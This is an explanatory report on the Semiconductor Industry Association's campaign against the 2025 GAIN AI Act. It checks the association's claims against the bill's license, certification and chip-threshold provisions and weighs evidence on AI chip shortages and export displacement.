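# The Semiconductor Industry Association's fight against the GAIN AI Act

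## What the GAIN AI Act would have required, and whom SIA speaks for

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or GAIN AI Act, was a proposal in the US Congress to give American buyers of advanced AI chips priority over buyers in China and some other countries. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the Washington trade group that represents US chip companies, asked Congress to keep the act out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The Senate included the act in the version of the NDAA it passed in October. The government-technology outlet MeriTalk reported that the final bill, which congressional negotiators released in December, did not contain it.

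The two sides disagreed about the act's merits and about how it would affect ordinary foreign sales. Its wording largely explains why, because the act contained two separate rules, one covering most of the world and the other a much smaller group of countries, and short descriptions often conflate them.

### SIA and its members

Semicon Leaders Asia's *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su Elected Chair of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025) reports that SIA's members make up 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms based elsewhere. SIA's own timeline lists Robert Noyce of Intel and Jerry Sanders of AMD among the association's five founders.

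Nvidia and AMD are the SIA members that matter most here, because they sell the AI chips at issue. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, became chair of SIA's board in November 2025, about two months after the letter to Congress. An SIA board list includes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, but it also includes Patrick Gelsinger as chief executive of Intel, a job he left in 2024, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia still had a seat in September 2025. Either way, Nvidia and SIA were on the same side. The news aggregator Briefly lists both among the act's opponents in *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*.

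The act would barely have affected most of the other companies on that list. Texas Instruments mainly sells analog chips, and Skyworks and Qorvo sell radio parts for phones. Such products fall far below the act's performance thresholds. The direct burden would have fallen on a few large members.

Foreign sales matter to all of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls its industry one of America's top export industries. A company pays most of the cost of a new chip before it sells the first one, so sales in each additional market help pay for the next design.

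### Export licenses, and why a defense bill can change them

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled product to a foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licenses for chips. BIS controls exports of American and some foreign-made goods, software and technology on national security and foreign policy grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the push for tighter chip controls to 2018.

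The effect of a license requirement depends on how BIS reviews the applications. The think tank CSIS makes this point in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* about an earlier rule that "prohibited" selling advanced memory chips to China. The rule actually required a license and applied a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to approve. Under a more lenient review policy, the same requirement mostly adds paperwork and delay.

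The Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls. When Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a revised GAIN AI Act as a standalone bill in November 2025, the Senate referred it to that committee (U.S. Senate, *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, 2025). The NDAA comes from the Armed Services Committee, and senators offer floor amendments to it on many subjects, which in 2025 included affordable housing, microreactors and illegal fishing. An amendment that is adopted becomes part of a bill that Congress treats as must-pass, and the Banking Committee doesn't have to hold a hearing or a vote on it.

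The last stage is even less open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the House and Senate did not set up a formal conference committee for the 2026 bill. Leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiated a single text and put it into an unrelated bill, and each chamber then voted on the whole bill. GAIN could enter the defense bill without a Banking Committee vote, but a few negotiators could also remove it without a separate vote anywhere.

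### Two rules with different reach

Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted the September text as Senate Amendment 3714, which appears in full in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

The first rule is that BIS "shall require a license" for any export of an advanced chip or a product containing one, as well as for any reexport (shipping it from one foreign country to another) or transfer between parties inside a foreign country. The only exemptions are for destinations in country groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 of the export regulations, which include close allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan. The text sets no standard for judging license applications, so the effect on a buyer in, say, Saudi Arabia would have depended on how BIS chose to review them.

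The second rule requires exporters to certify in the license application that US customers have had the first chance to buy. It applies only to two groups of destinations. The first is countries under a "comprehensive United States arms embargo", a phrase the text doesn't define but which its sponsors plainly meant to include China. The second is "countries of concern", which the September text defines as countries that the Director of National Intelligence assesses are hosting, or intend to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. China would therefore be covered as an embargoed country, and the "country of concern" category would mostly cover third countries with, for example, a Chinese base. The Saudi buyer would face the certification only if the Director made such a finding about Saudi Arabia.

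So only the second rule puts Americans first in line, which is easy to miss. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the act makes chipmakers who export prioritize US-based customers, without mentioning where the exports are going. A law firm's summary, Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues' *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (2025), opens by saying that US customers would get priority before chipmakers sell "abroad", and only further down limits this to embargoed countries and countries of concern. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) correctly reported in early September that American firms would come before China and other countries of concern.

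To certify, an exporter has to have given US buyers a right of first refusal, which the text breaks into steps:

1. On deciding to make the sale, the exporter publishes a notice that US buyers can see, stating its intent to sell and the terms, including price and quantity.
2. It waits at least 15 business days. During that time any US person (the term takes in companies and universities) may ask to buy all or part of the lot on the same terms.
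3. It gives those who ask preference over the foreign buyer.

The exporter also has to state that it has no current backlog of US requests for the chip "or a comparable" one, and that it cannot foresee the export causing such a backlog or reducing the production capacity that serves US buyers of the chip. It must also state that it is not giving foreign customers better prices or terms than American ones.

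If the certification is missing, BIS "shall deny the application". Even if an exporter certifies everything, nothing in the text requires BIS to approve the application. A nonbinding preamble says US policy should be to deny licenses for the most powerful chips and to restrict weaker ones for as long as Americans are waiting for them. That suggests the sponsors had the weaker chips in mind when they wrote the queueing rule.

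The bill left much of the detail to BIS, which would have had 90 days to write regulations, create a web portal for the notices, set penalties for false statements and decide how to measure a backlog.

### Which chips count

The September text defines an "advanced integrated circuit" by three measures. Total processing performance (TPP), which the export rules use to measure computing power, is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, and it prevents designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one big processor into several small, dense ones. Bandwidth is the speed at which data moves. The law firm Pillsbury explains "total DRAM bandwidth" as the aggregate bandwidth between the chip and its memory. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of the chip's links to other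 chips.

A chip needs to cross only one of the thresholds. This matters for Nvidia's H20, which the company built to fit earlier limits on exports to China. The H20 is commonly listed at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a chip area of about 814 square millimeters, memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second and interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. Those figures give it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368 and a performance density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

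| Line in the September text | H20 | Over the line? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, TPP is about 1% short |
| TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, density is too low |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Yes, nearly three times over |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s | 900 GB/s | No |
| Memory plus interconnect, 1,700 GB/s | 4,900 GB/s | Yes |

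The H20's computing power alone would not have met either test, though it comes very close on the first. The bill would have covered the chip because of its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is a sensible measure because a chatbot has to read a large part of its model from memory for roughly every word it produces, and the speed of that reading often limits the system more than the speed of its arithmetic.

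### A sale of 10,000 H20s

Suppose Nvidia agrees to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese internet company at $12,000 each (an invented price). China is under a US arms embargo, so Nvidia needs both a license and a certification.

Suppose Nvidia posts the offer of 10,000 chips at $12,000 each on the BIS portal. American buyers then have three weeks to respond. A university asks for 500 chips and a startup asks for 2,500. Each must match the price and other terms of the Chinese order but not its size, and BIS's procedures must allow small requests to be combined to cover the full lot. Nvidia sets aside 3,000 chips for the two American buyers and has 7,000 left for China. If the American requests had totaled 10,000, Nvidia would have sold the same number of chips at the same price, but none to the Chinese customer.

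So far the act has delayed Nvidia by three weeks and lost it part of an order. The remaining statements are harder because they concern Nvidia's whole business, not only these 10,000 chips.

Suppose an American cloud company has been waiting months for one of Nvidia's stronger processors and does not want an H20. The wait matters only if the stronger processor counts as "comparable". If it does, Nvidia has a backlog, cannot truthfully certify, and loses the sale of all 7,000 remaining chips, even though no American wants them. The September text does not specify whether it counts, so BIS would have had to settle that in its regulations. For a company with long queues at home, the answer could decide whether it sells to China at all.

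Production capacity raises a similar problem. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so it presumably makes few H20s for American customers, and the half of the statement about reducing that production looks easy to sign. The other half covers whether the export will foreseeably create a backlog, including for comparable chips. If H20s take up factory time that would otherwise go to processors for American data centers, whether Nvidia could sign again depends on whether those processors count as "comparable" to the H20.

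The pricing statement refers to "foreign persons", not just the Chinese buyer. Read literally, this means that a discount on H20s for a customer in Germany could invalidate the certification for the sale to China if Nvidia did not also offer the discount to Americans.

If Nvidia can sign everything, the application goes to BIS for a decision. If it cannot, BIS must refuse.

If Nvidia sold the same 10,000 chips to a Saudi company, it would have to apply for a license, but the act would not require notice, a three-week wait or a statement about backlogs, so long as Saudi Arabia is not a country of concern. For a sale to a Japanese buyer, the act would not require a license either.

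### The wording the Senate passed

The Senate took up the GAIN text as part of Amendment 3748, a substitute for the entire defense bill, rather than through Amendment 3714. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, proposed the substitute on September 4, and the law firm Akin, in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), found the GAIN text on page 80 of it. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296* (2025) shows that the Senate agreed to the substitute "as modified" by unanimous consent on October 9. That page's list of further amendments does not include 3714, which is consistent with the substitute already containing the provision.

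The rules seem to have stayed the same, though the words "as modified" mean the text could have changed. Pagano and colleagues, writing after the vote, place the act in section 6083 of the Senate's bill. Their summary has the same exempt country groups, 15 business days, statements on backlog, capacity and pricing, mandatory denial, and definition of a country of concern.

Their summary omits the chip thresholds, which differ between the September versions. Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan offered the House counterpart, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which adds a threshold of 4,800 TPP regardless of density. It also covers anything in the existing export categories for advanced chips and computers, along with "functionally equivalent" products. Moolenaar's definition could therefore cover a large chip with low density that Banks's does not. The difference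 doesn't affect the H20, because both versions have the same bandwidth thresholds.

The license requirement changed more in the next rewrite. The U.S. House of Representatives' second *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a draft dated October 30, would require a license only for chips meant for data centers, and only when the buyer is in a country of concern or has its headquarters or parent company there.

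## SIA's objections checked against the wording of the bill

On September 5, 2025, SIA's president and chief executive, John Neuffer (2025), wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers and asked them to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill. He sent copies to the senior Republican and Democrat on seven committees, including Elizabeth Warren, a sponsor of the act.

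Neuffer complained, correctly, that the act had skipped the usual committee review. Much of the rest of the letter consists of predictions about chip sales and investment, but eight of its claims are about what the act would require, and readers can check those against the September text.

The letter attacked both the provision in Wicker's Senate substitute and House amendment 900, evidently Moolenaar's. The accuracy of Neuffer's claim about memory chips depends on the House text's wider definition of a covered chip.

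### Denial without a certification

According to Neuffer, the act "requires a presumption of denial for all license applications" if a company cannot certify that no American wants the chips or that supply will not suffer. "All" is wrong, because the certification applied only to exports to arms-embargoed countries and countries of concern. An application to sell chips to Thailand would normally not have needed one. The letter omits this distinction, so a congressional aide who read only the letter would have thought that American buyers had priority over buyers in every other country.

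The September text in the Congressional Record makes refusal mandatory when the certification is missing. "Presumption of denial" is therefore too mild, because an applicant can overcome a presumption.

The letter also misdescribes what the exporter would certify. Neuffer wrote of "no U.S. demand by any single U.S. person", but the exporter had to state that it had no backlog of American requests. An American company that orders chips and receives them has demand but adds nothing to a backlog. The phrase "any single U.S. person" is more accurate, because the text sets no minimum number or size of unfilled requests.

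### Signals of interest and the meaning of "backlog"

Neuffer claimed that any US person could "indefinitely halt" an export, even just by signaling interest in buying. The right of first refusal doesn't work that way. An American has to ask to buy the chips on the posted terms, and once the window of at least 15 business days closes, the exporter can fill those requests and apply to sell the rest abroad. However, the text sets no deadline for completing a purchase, so an American could claim the whole lot and never sign a contract. BIS would have had to write penalties for misrepresentation, which might have deterred fake buyers, but the text doesn't require it to write a procedure for releasing the chips.

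The backlog statement is a bigger problem for exporters because it has no time limit. The September text defines neither "backlog" nor "request". If a startup emailed Nvidia to ask for 50 chips at half the usual price and Nvidia declined, that might count as an unfilled request, and Nvidia could not truthfully make the statement for as long as the startup kept asking. BIS could have ruled this out when it wrote its metrics for measuring a backlog, but the text did not require it to. SIA was therefore right that an indefinite halt was possible, although it would have come from the backlog statement rather than the purchase window.

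The same gap supports Neuffer's correctly hedged claim that normal production time "may be considered a 'backlog'". Chips take months to make, and factories make many of them to order, so on any given day a healthy chipmaker has accepted orders that it hasn't yet delivered. Companies commonly call these orders their backlog when they report to investors. Under that meaning, nobody could ever certify. This is probably SIA's best point about the September wording.

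### Publishing prices and customers

Neuffer wrote that applicants would have to publish confidential information about "pricing, customers, and other normal business operations". He was correct about pricing, because the notice to American buyers had to include the price.

The bill is less clear about whether a company must disclose its customers. It requires notice of intent to sell "to the person in that country", which could mean naming the buyer or only stating that there is one. SIA's phrase "other normal business operations" is too broad, since the notice covers one transaction and not the company's business in general.

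Neuffer's antitrust worry is reasonable. AMD is a US person, so it could have looked up what Nvidia charged a Chinese customer, and Nvidia could have done the same to AMD. Rivals who can see each other's current prices can more easily keep prices high without an agreement. But the notice applied only to sales that needed a certification, so prices charged in most of the world would have stayed private.

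### Transfers within a company

The letter warned that the act would "prevent the routine intracompany transfers of such technologies". The September text indeed has no exception for a company that ships chips to its own staff. It covers any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", even without a sale.

The act would have required no license for shipments to a company lab in Taiwan, Israel, India or Singapore, because all four are in the exempt country groups. A shipment to a lab in Malaysia would have needed a license, which would have meant paperwork and delay but not necessarily a refusal.

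The word "prevent" could have been accurate for China. A company sending a test board to its own Shanghai office would have had to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal, but the text defines that right around a decision to enter into "a transaction for the sale" of the chip, and this transfer is not a sale. The drafters seem not to have considered whether the company could certify in this case. It may have been able to because it had nothing to offer, or it may not have been able to at all, in which case BIS would have had to refuse.

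### Game consoles

Neuffer said the act would reach chips that need no license today, "like those for gaming consoles". For most consoles, this is an exaggeration. Sony's standard PlayStation 5 performs about 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 330, and its memory bandwidth is 448 gigabytes per second. Both figures are far below the act's thresholds.

The PlayStation 5 Pro, however, does meet the act's threshold by Sony's figures. Sony rates its processor at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 300 × 8, or 2,400. The act covered a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density was at least 3.2. At a TPP of 2,400, any chip smaller than 750 square millimeters is that dense, and console processors are less than half that size. The export rules count only performance on dense matrices, so the official figure could be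 lower than Sony's, but it would have to be more than a third lower to put the chip below the threshold.

The Pro needs no license under the existing rules. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explained in 2023 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chips not "designed or marketed" for data centers only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Even then, the controls are lighter than those on data center chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes an exemption for consumer chips and a notification requirement for a few high-end gaming chips.

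The September text does not limit its controls to data-center chips. It would have required a license to ship a PlayStation 5 Pro to Chile and a certification to ship one to China, so SIA's example is accurate for at least one console on sale at the time.

### More than 140 new countries

The claim that the act would "extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries" is the easiest to test, because the act took its exemptions from lists that BIS keeps. One exempt group, A:4, consists of all members except China, Russia and Belarus of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. That is why Serbia and Kazakhstan were exempt while Chile and Thailand were not.

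The lists in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, adjusted to September 2025, give these totals:

| Foreign destinations | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Exempt from the act's license requirement | 49 |
| Not exempt | about 150 |
| Not exempt, but already needing a license for AI chips | 45 |
| Not exempt and newly needing one | about 105 |

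"More than 140" is about right for the number of destinations that would have needed a license, but too high for the number where that requirement would have been new. The 45 include China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and CSET's account shows that BIS had required licenses for data-center chips going to nearly all of them since 2023. BIS refused most applications for arms-embargoed countries and expected to approve most of the others.

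Neuffer's figure of 140 countries can be defended if it is read as covering chips like the PlayStation's. No existing rule covered that chip, so all 150 or so destinations would have been new for it. Neuffer's sentence mentions chips that are currently free of licensing and then the 140 countries, without separating the two. For the AI chips, which were the main subject of the dispute, the increase was about 105 countries.

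The regulations already included a worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips, which the outgoing Biden administration added in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule. eCFR's *Regional stability*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, still had that wording in June 2026. But in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, as its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. The act would have restored by statute much of what the Trump administration had just stopped enforcing, which may explain some of the hostility to it better than the number of countries covered.

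The count could also change, because BIS can move a country from one group to another. In July 2026, it put the United Arab Emirates in A:5 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Under the September text, that move would have removed the country from the act's license list.

### Frozen thresholds

Neuffer's last objection to the wording was that the act would "codify and freeze already outdated" thresholds for "advanced compute and memory chips". He was right that it would freeze them. The September text sets the thresholds in statute and gives BIS no power to change them, so raising one would have taken another act of Congress.

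SIA's description of the bill's tests as "outdated" is partly a matter of opinion. The two computing thresholds match the bottom of the lower tier of data-center chips in BIS's October 2023 rule, so they were less than two years old. The interconnect test was older. CSET reports that BIS dropped it in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China around it, and that the act brought it back alongside a memory bandwidth test.

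Neuffer's claim that the act covered memory chips is correct for the House amendment but not for the Senate text. The Senate text applies only to circuits with "digital processing units", which excludes memory chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) also covers everything under the export category 3A090, which includes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor.

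Later events suggest the freeze would have mattered. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review for exports to China of commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP limit is almost nine times the act's 2,400. The two limits could have coexisted, because the BIS limit determines how applications are reviewed, not whether a chip needs a license. But under the act, every chip with a TPP between the two limits would have needed a certification before BIS could approve its export.

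### What the November text changed

Banks introduced the revised act as S. 3150 on November 6, 2025. Its cosponsors included Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader and one of the four people Neuffer had written to. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced a House companion, H.R. 5885, on October 31. The revisions overlap heavily with Neuffer's list, but that doesn't establish that his letter caused them. Neither bill includes its sponsors' reasons for rewriting the text.

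| SIA's objection | What the November text provides | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial without certification | Denial is still mandatory | Every application under the act now needs a certification |
| Halting a sale by signaling interest | A buyer must take "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking; BIS must write rules for requests made in bad faith | One genuine unfilled order can still block an export |
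| Production time as backlog | A backlog requires a documented request with quantity, price and delivery time, unfilled within standard lead times | "Commercially standard" has no definition |
| Publishing confidential information | S. 3150 requires no public disclosure of customers, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices | H.R. 5885 has no such clause |
| Transfers within a company | S. 3150 waives certification for products made exclusively for internal use | Ordinary chips sent to a company's own office in China |
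| Game consoles | Chips and products not designed or marketed for data centers are outside the act | Nothing |
| 140 new countries | Licenses only for buyers in countries of concern, or with headquarters or a parent company there | No new countries |
| Frozen thresholds | BIS may add parameters after 36 months (24 in H.R. 5885) | BIS still cannot raise or remove a threshold |

The largest change is geographic. The November text defines a country of concern as one in the export rules' arms-embargo or terrorism groups, plus Macau and Hong Kong. The Brookings analysis *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries. Exports of advanced data-center chips to these places already required licenses. The Director of National Intelligence no longer has a role in the definition, so Djibouti, where China has a naval base, would presumably have counted under the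 September text but not the November one.

The November rewrite is stricter in one respect. The September certification depended on where the chips were going, so it would not have covered a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany. The November text covers that sale because it applies based on where the buyer is headquartered. BIS has required a license for such sales since 2023, but has not required sellers to serve Americans first.

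The internal-use clause helps chipmakers less than it seems to. It covers a cloud company that designs processors for its own data centers and doesn't sell them. But a commercial processor that Nvidia sends to its own engineers in Shanghai is not a product made "exclusively for internal use", so Neuffer's objection still holds for China.

The confidentiality clause fixes one problem but makes the right of first refusal less clear. The September version of the bill required American buyers to match the posted price. S. 3150 drops both the posted price and the duty to match it. If a buyer inquires and can't agree with the seller on price, it isn't clear whether the buyer has exercised the right of first refusal. H.R. 5885 keeps the rule that Americans buy on the terms offered.

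Both bills also add something SIA's letter had not asked for, a license exemption for "trusted" US companies. It is for companies that use chips abroad, such as a cloud provider with a data center in Saudi Arabia. The provider could ship its chips there without a license if it kept ownership and control of them and the destination was not a country of concern. To qualify, it would need:

- physical and cyber security good enough to prevent diversion of the chips;
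- no more than half of its total computing power outside the United States;
- no more than 10% ownership by entities based in countries of concern;
- an annual audit or attestation.

S. 3150 adds a preference for chips from factories that support the revival of American manufacturing. It also seems to contain a drafting error. Its exemption waives the license requirements in sections 742.4 and 744.23 of the export regulations, while H.R. 5885 waives those in sections 742.6 and 744.23. According to the eCFR, the main destination-based requirement for AI chips is in section 742.6, so the Senate exemption, read literally, would have left it in place.

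### The 12-month forecast

S. 3150 keeps the hardest part of the certification for a chipmaker, forecasting the export's effects, but narrows it. The September version would have required an exporter to state that it "cannot foresee" the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for Americans, with no time limit. S. 3150 limits the forecast to the 12 months after the export and to what the company can "reasonably foresee" from material information it has.

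That is a fairer standard, but the material information includes what the company tells its investors. If a chief executive says on an earnings call that demand will exceed supply through next year, a BIS official could compare that remark with a certification that exports to China will leave no American order waiting. The exporter would have to argue that the shortage would exist anyway and that the export didn't add to it. That argument would not support the separate statement that the company has no *current* backlog, which must be true whatever caused the delay.

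Many cases would depend on two undefined phrases. If every customer waits a year for a popular processor, a year might count as the "commercially standard" lead time, and even a severe shortage would produce no backlog. If BIS instead used the usual wait when there is no shortage, almost any company with a queue would fail the backlog test.

The November backlog statement covers "comparable" chips that use a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". This is narrower than the September wording, which had no such qualifier. But weaker chips for China may well share factories and suppliers with stronger chips for American data centers. Neuffer had called the certification "virtually impossible" to make. Under the November text, that is too strong as a general claim, but it could still be true of a company whose American customers are waiting longer than usual for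 chips from the same production lines.

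## Evidence on the chip shortage and on lost foreign sales

SIA's case against the GAIN AI Act depended on the claims that American buyers could already get enough AI chips and that the act would push foreign customers to other suppliers. The first claim is easier to check because a shortage shows up in orders, stocks and factory schedules. The act never took effect, so nobody could observe its effect on sales.

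### What "sold out" meant

On August 27, 2025, nine days before SIA's letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "the buzz is, everything is sold out", including the H200 and its predecessor, the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100, H200 GPUs are not sold out* reports that Huang also said large cloud companies were renting capacity from one another and AI startups were scrambling for it.

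Supporters of the act quickly used the remark. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the think tank American Compass sent senators a letter quoting Huang as evidence that chips were scarce (ARI, 2025). The quotation starts at "Everything's sold out" and omits "the buzz is", which makes a comment about market talk look like a statement about Nvidia's own inventory.

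Nvidia denied that it was short of H100 or H200 chips. In a statement on X, reproduced in TipRanks' *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*, the company said its cloud partners could rent out all they had online, but that it had "more than enough" of both chips to fill new orders without delay. Full use of existing chips doesn't prove a shortage, because a cloud company whose processors are all busy may still be able to buy more. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo made the same point and added that waits of several months may be normal for anyone ordering advanced processors.

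Sales estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the think tank Institute for Progress, support Nvidia's position on the H100 and H200. Combined sales of the two chips fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock by then.

But Nvidia's promise to fill every order covered only the H100 and H200. The company said only that H20 sales had not reduced the supply of Blackwell, its newer and much more popular line. ARI's letter cites an October 2024 trade-press report that Blackwell chips were booked out for roughly 12 months, and IFP cites a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025.

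Such figures go out of date quickly. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's supply chain has 'massive improvement' in AI GPU deliveries* reports that UBS analysts put the wait for Nvidia's AI processors at 8 to 11 months in late 2023 and at only 3 to 4 months soon afterward. The 12-month figure dates from when Blackwell was new, so it is weak evidence about waits in September 2025. Triolo is also right that a long wait doesn't prove a shortage. The relevant question for the act is whether turning down a Chinese order would shorten an American buyer's wait.

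### Whether a chip for China displaces one for an American

Before the bill existed, Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, had argued that any Nvidia chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, he wrote that since 2022 there had been many willing buyers for every Nvidia chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make. His evidence includes Oracle cofounder Larry Ellison's account of a dinner at which Ellison and Elon Musk begged Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang for more processors. But Allen's argument holds only if TSMC and its suppliers couldn't have made extra chips for China.

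Nvidia answered that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products". That is true of H20s already in a warehouse, but for new H20s it depends on what goes into them. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the act, told Transformer that H20s have the same components and come from the same factories as the chips for American buyers, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead.

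Making AI chips requires three scarce inputs: processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging. TSMC prints the processors on silicon wafers. Memory makers build HBM by stacking thin memory chips. Packaging lines then join the processors and memory stacks, mostly with a TSMC process called CoWoS. A shortage of any one input limits the number of finished chips.

IFP checked how far the H200 competes with newer chips for each of these in 2026, after BIS had begun considering H200 exports to China case by case:

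| Input | Overlap between the H200 and newer Nvidia chips | Supply in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers | H200 and Blackwell use versions of one TSMC process; the next generation, Rubin, uses another with 85–90% of the same tools | Main production lines full through at least mid-year |
| HBM | H200 and the Blackwell B200 use the same eight-layer stacks | All three major makers sold out for the year |
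| Packaging | Different versions of CoWoS, with some of the same equipment | Oversubscribed through at least mid-year |

The memory overlap allows a rough estimate of how much computing power American buyers lose when an H200 is sold to China. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight, so making 100,000 H200s takes the memory for 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for an H200. Each H200 sold to China therefore deprives American buyers of 3,375 trillion operations per second (0.75 × 4,500), about 1.7 times what the Chinese buyer gains. IFP treats this as a maximum because the estimate assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more of these stacks.

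Further evidence suggests that manufacturing capacity was short. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand* (2025) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said at SIA's awards ceremony in November 2025 that advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use. SIA had asked Congress to drop the act less than three months earlier. TechInsights, a market research firm, concluded in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) that extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers". In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, who leads an AI research team at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that "we're all supply constrained" and that Huang sometimes refused the team processors because customers had already bought them. Nvidia had an interest in denying a shortage, so Catanzaro's admission deserves more weight than the company's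 denials.

In March 2026, The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and given the TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether chips for China displace other production. If the report is right, Nvidia treated the two as alternative uses of the same capacity, but the report doesn't show that any particular American order arrived sooner.

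This evidence does not settle the narrower dispute about the H20 in 2025. TSMC executives said in the third quarter of that year that CoWoS capacity was sold out into 2026, and the H20 belongs to the same Hopper family as the H200, which uses CoWoS. Nvidia's claim was therefore believable for H20s in stock but doubtful for newly made ones. Only Nvidia's production records could show how many of each it was selling. The packaging argument is also somewhat weaker because IFP reports that an outside company, Amkor, was packaging most of the H200s for China.

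IFP found little public evidence that exporting existing stock would take chips from Americans. China was reportedly paying about $27,000 per H200, below the $30,000 to $34,000 listed online for American buyers, though some large customers reportedly paid as little as $17,000. Whether any American would have bought at the Chinese price is private information that the right of first refusal in the September text would have revealed.

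### Whether more chips would have helped

Companies can't use chips without enough power to run them. Brookings quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power rather than processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that month that power was perhaps the bottleneck and that chips might become one later. Brookings discloses that both companies are donors. According to War on the Rocks (2025), both backed the act, so the Brookings article argued against their position.

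Brookings's argument has since weakened. IFP quotes Microsoft executives as saying in January 2026 that demand still exceeded supply in the company's cloud business. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* blames the shortage on TSMC, whose investment fell in both 2023 and 2024, and calls it a de facto brake on AI construction. By contrast, in July 2025, when the administration was reopening H20 sales to China, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

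American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* raises a different objection, that startups and universities struggle to buy chips because a few giant cloud companies get most of them and prices are high and opaque. The right to claim part of a large order would have helped with some of this, but a university would still have needed the money to buy the chips.

ARI also argued that if there were no shortage, the act would cost Nvidia nothing, since Nvidia could supply every American customer and then export. That argument holds only if BIS would not count normal production time as a backlog.

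### Foreign buyers and the diffusion rule

Critics of the act compared it with the Biden administration's abandoned AI diffusion rule. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade attorney Thomas Howell argues that GAIN would revive key parts of that rule. He says the rule sorted countries into three groups, with a small group of close allies, a larger group facing severe limits, and a group including China and Russia that could not buy at all. Nvidia had made the same comparison in a statement to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), whose title quotes the company's description of the thinking behind the old rule.

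The comparison with the diffusion rule fits the September text's broad license requirement, but it fits less well for the right of first refusal, where Howell saw the resemblance. The diffusion rule gave Americans no such right, and GAIN's right of first refusal applied to far fewer countries than the rule did. The November text removed the worldwide license requirement, so little of the comparison still applied.

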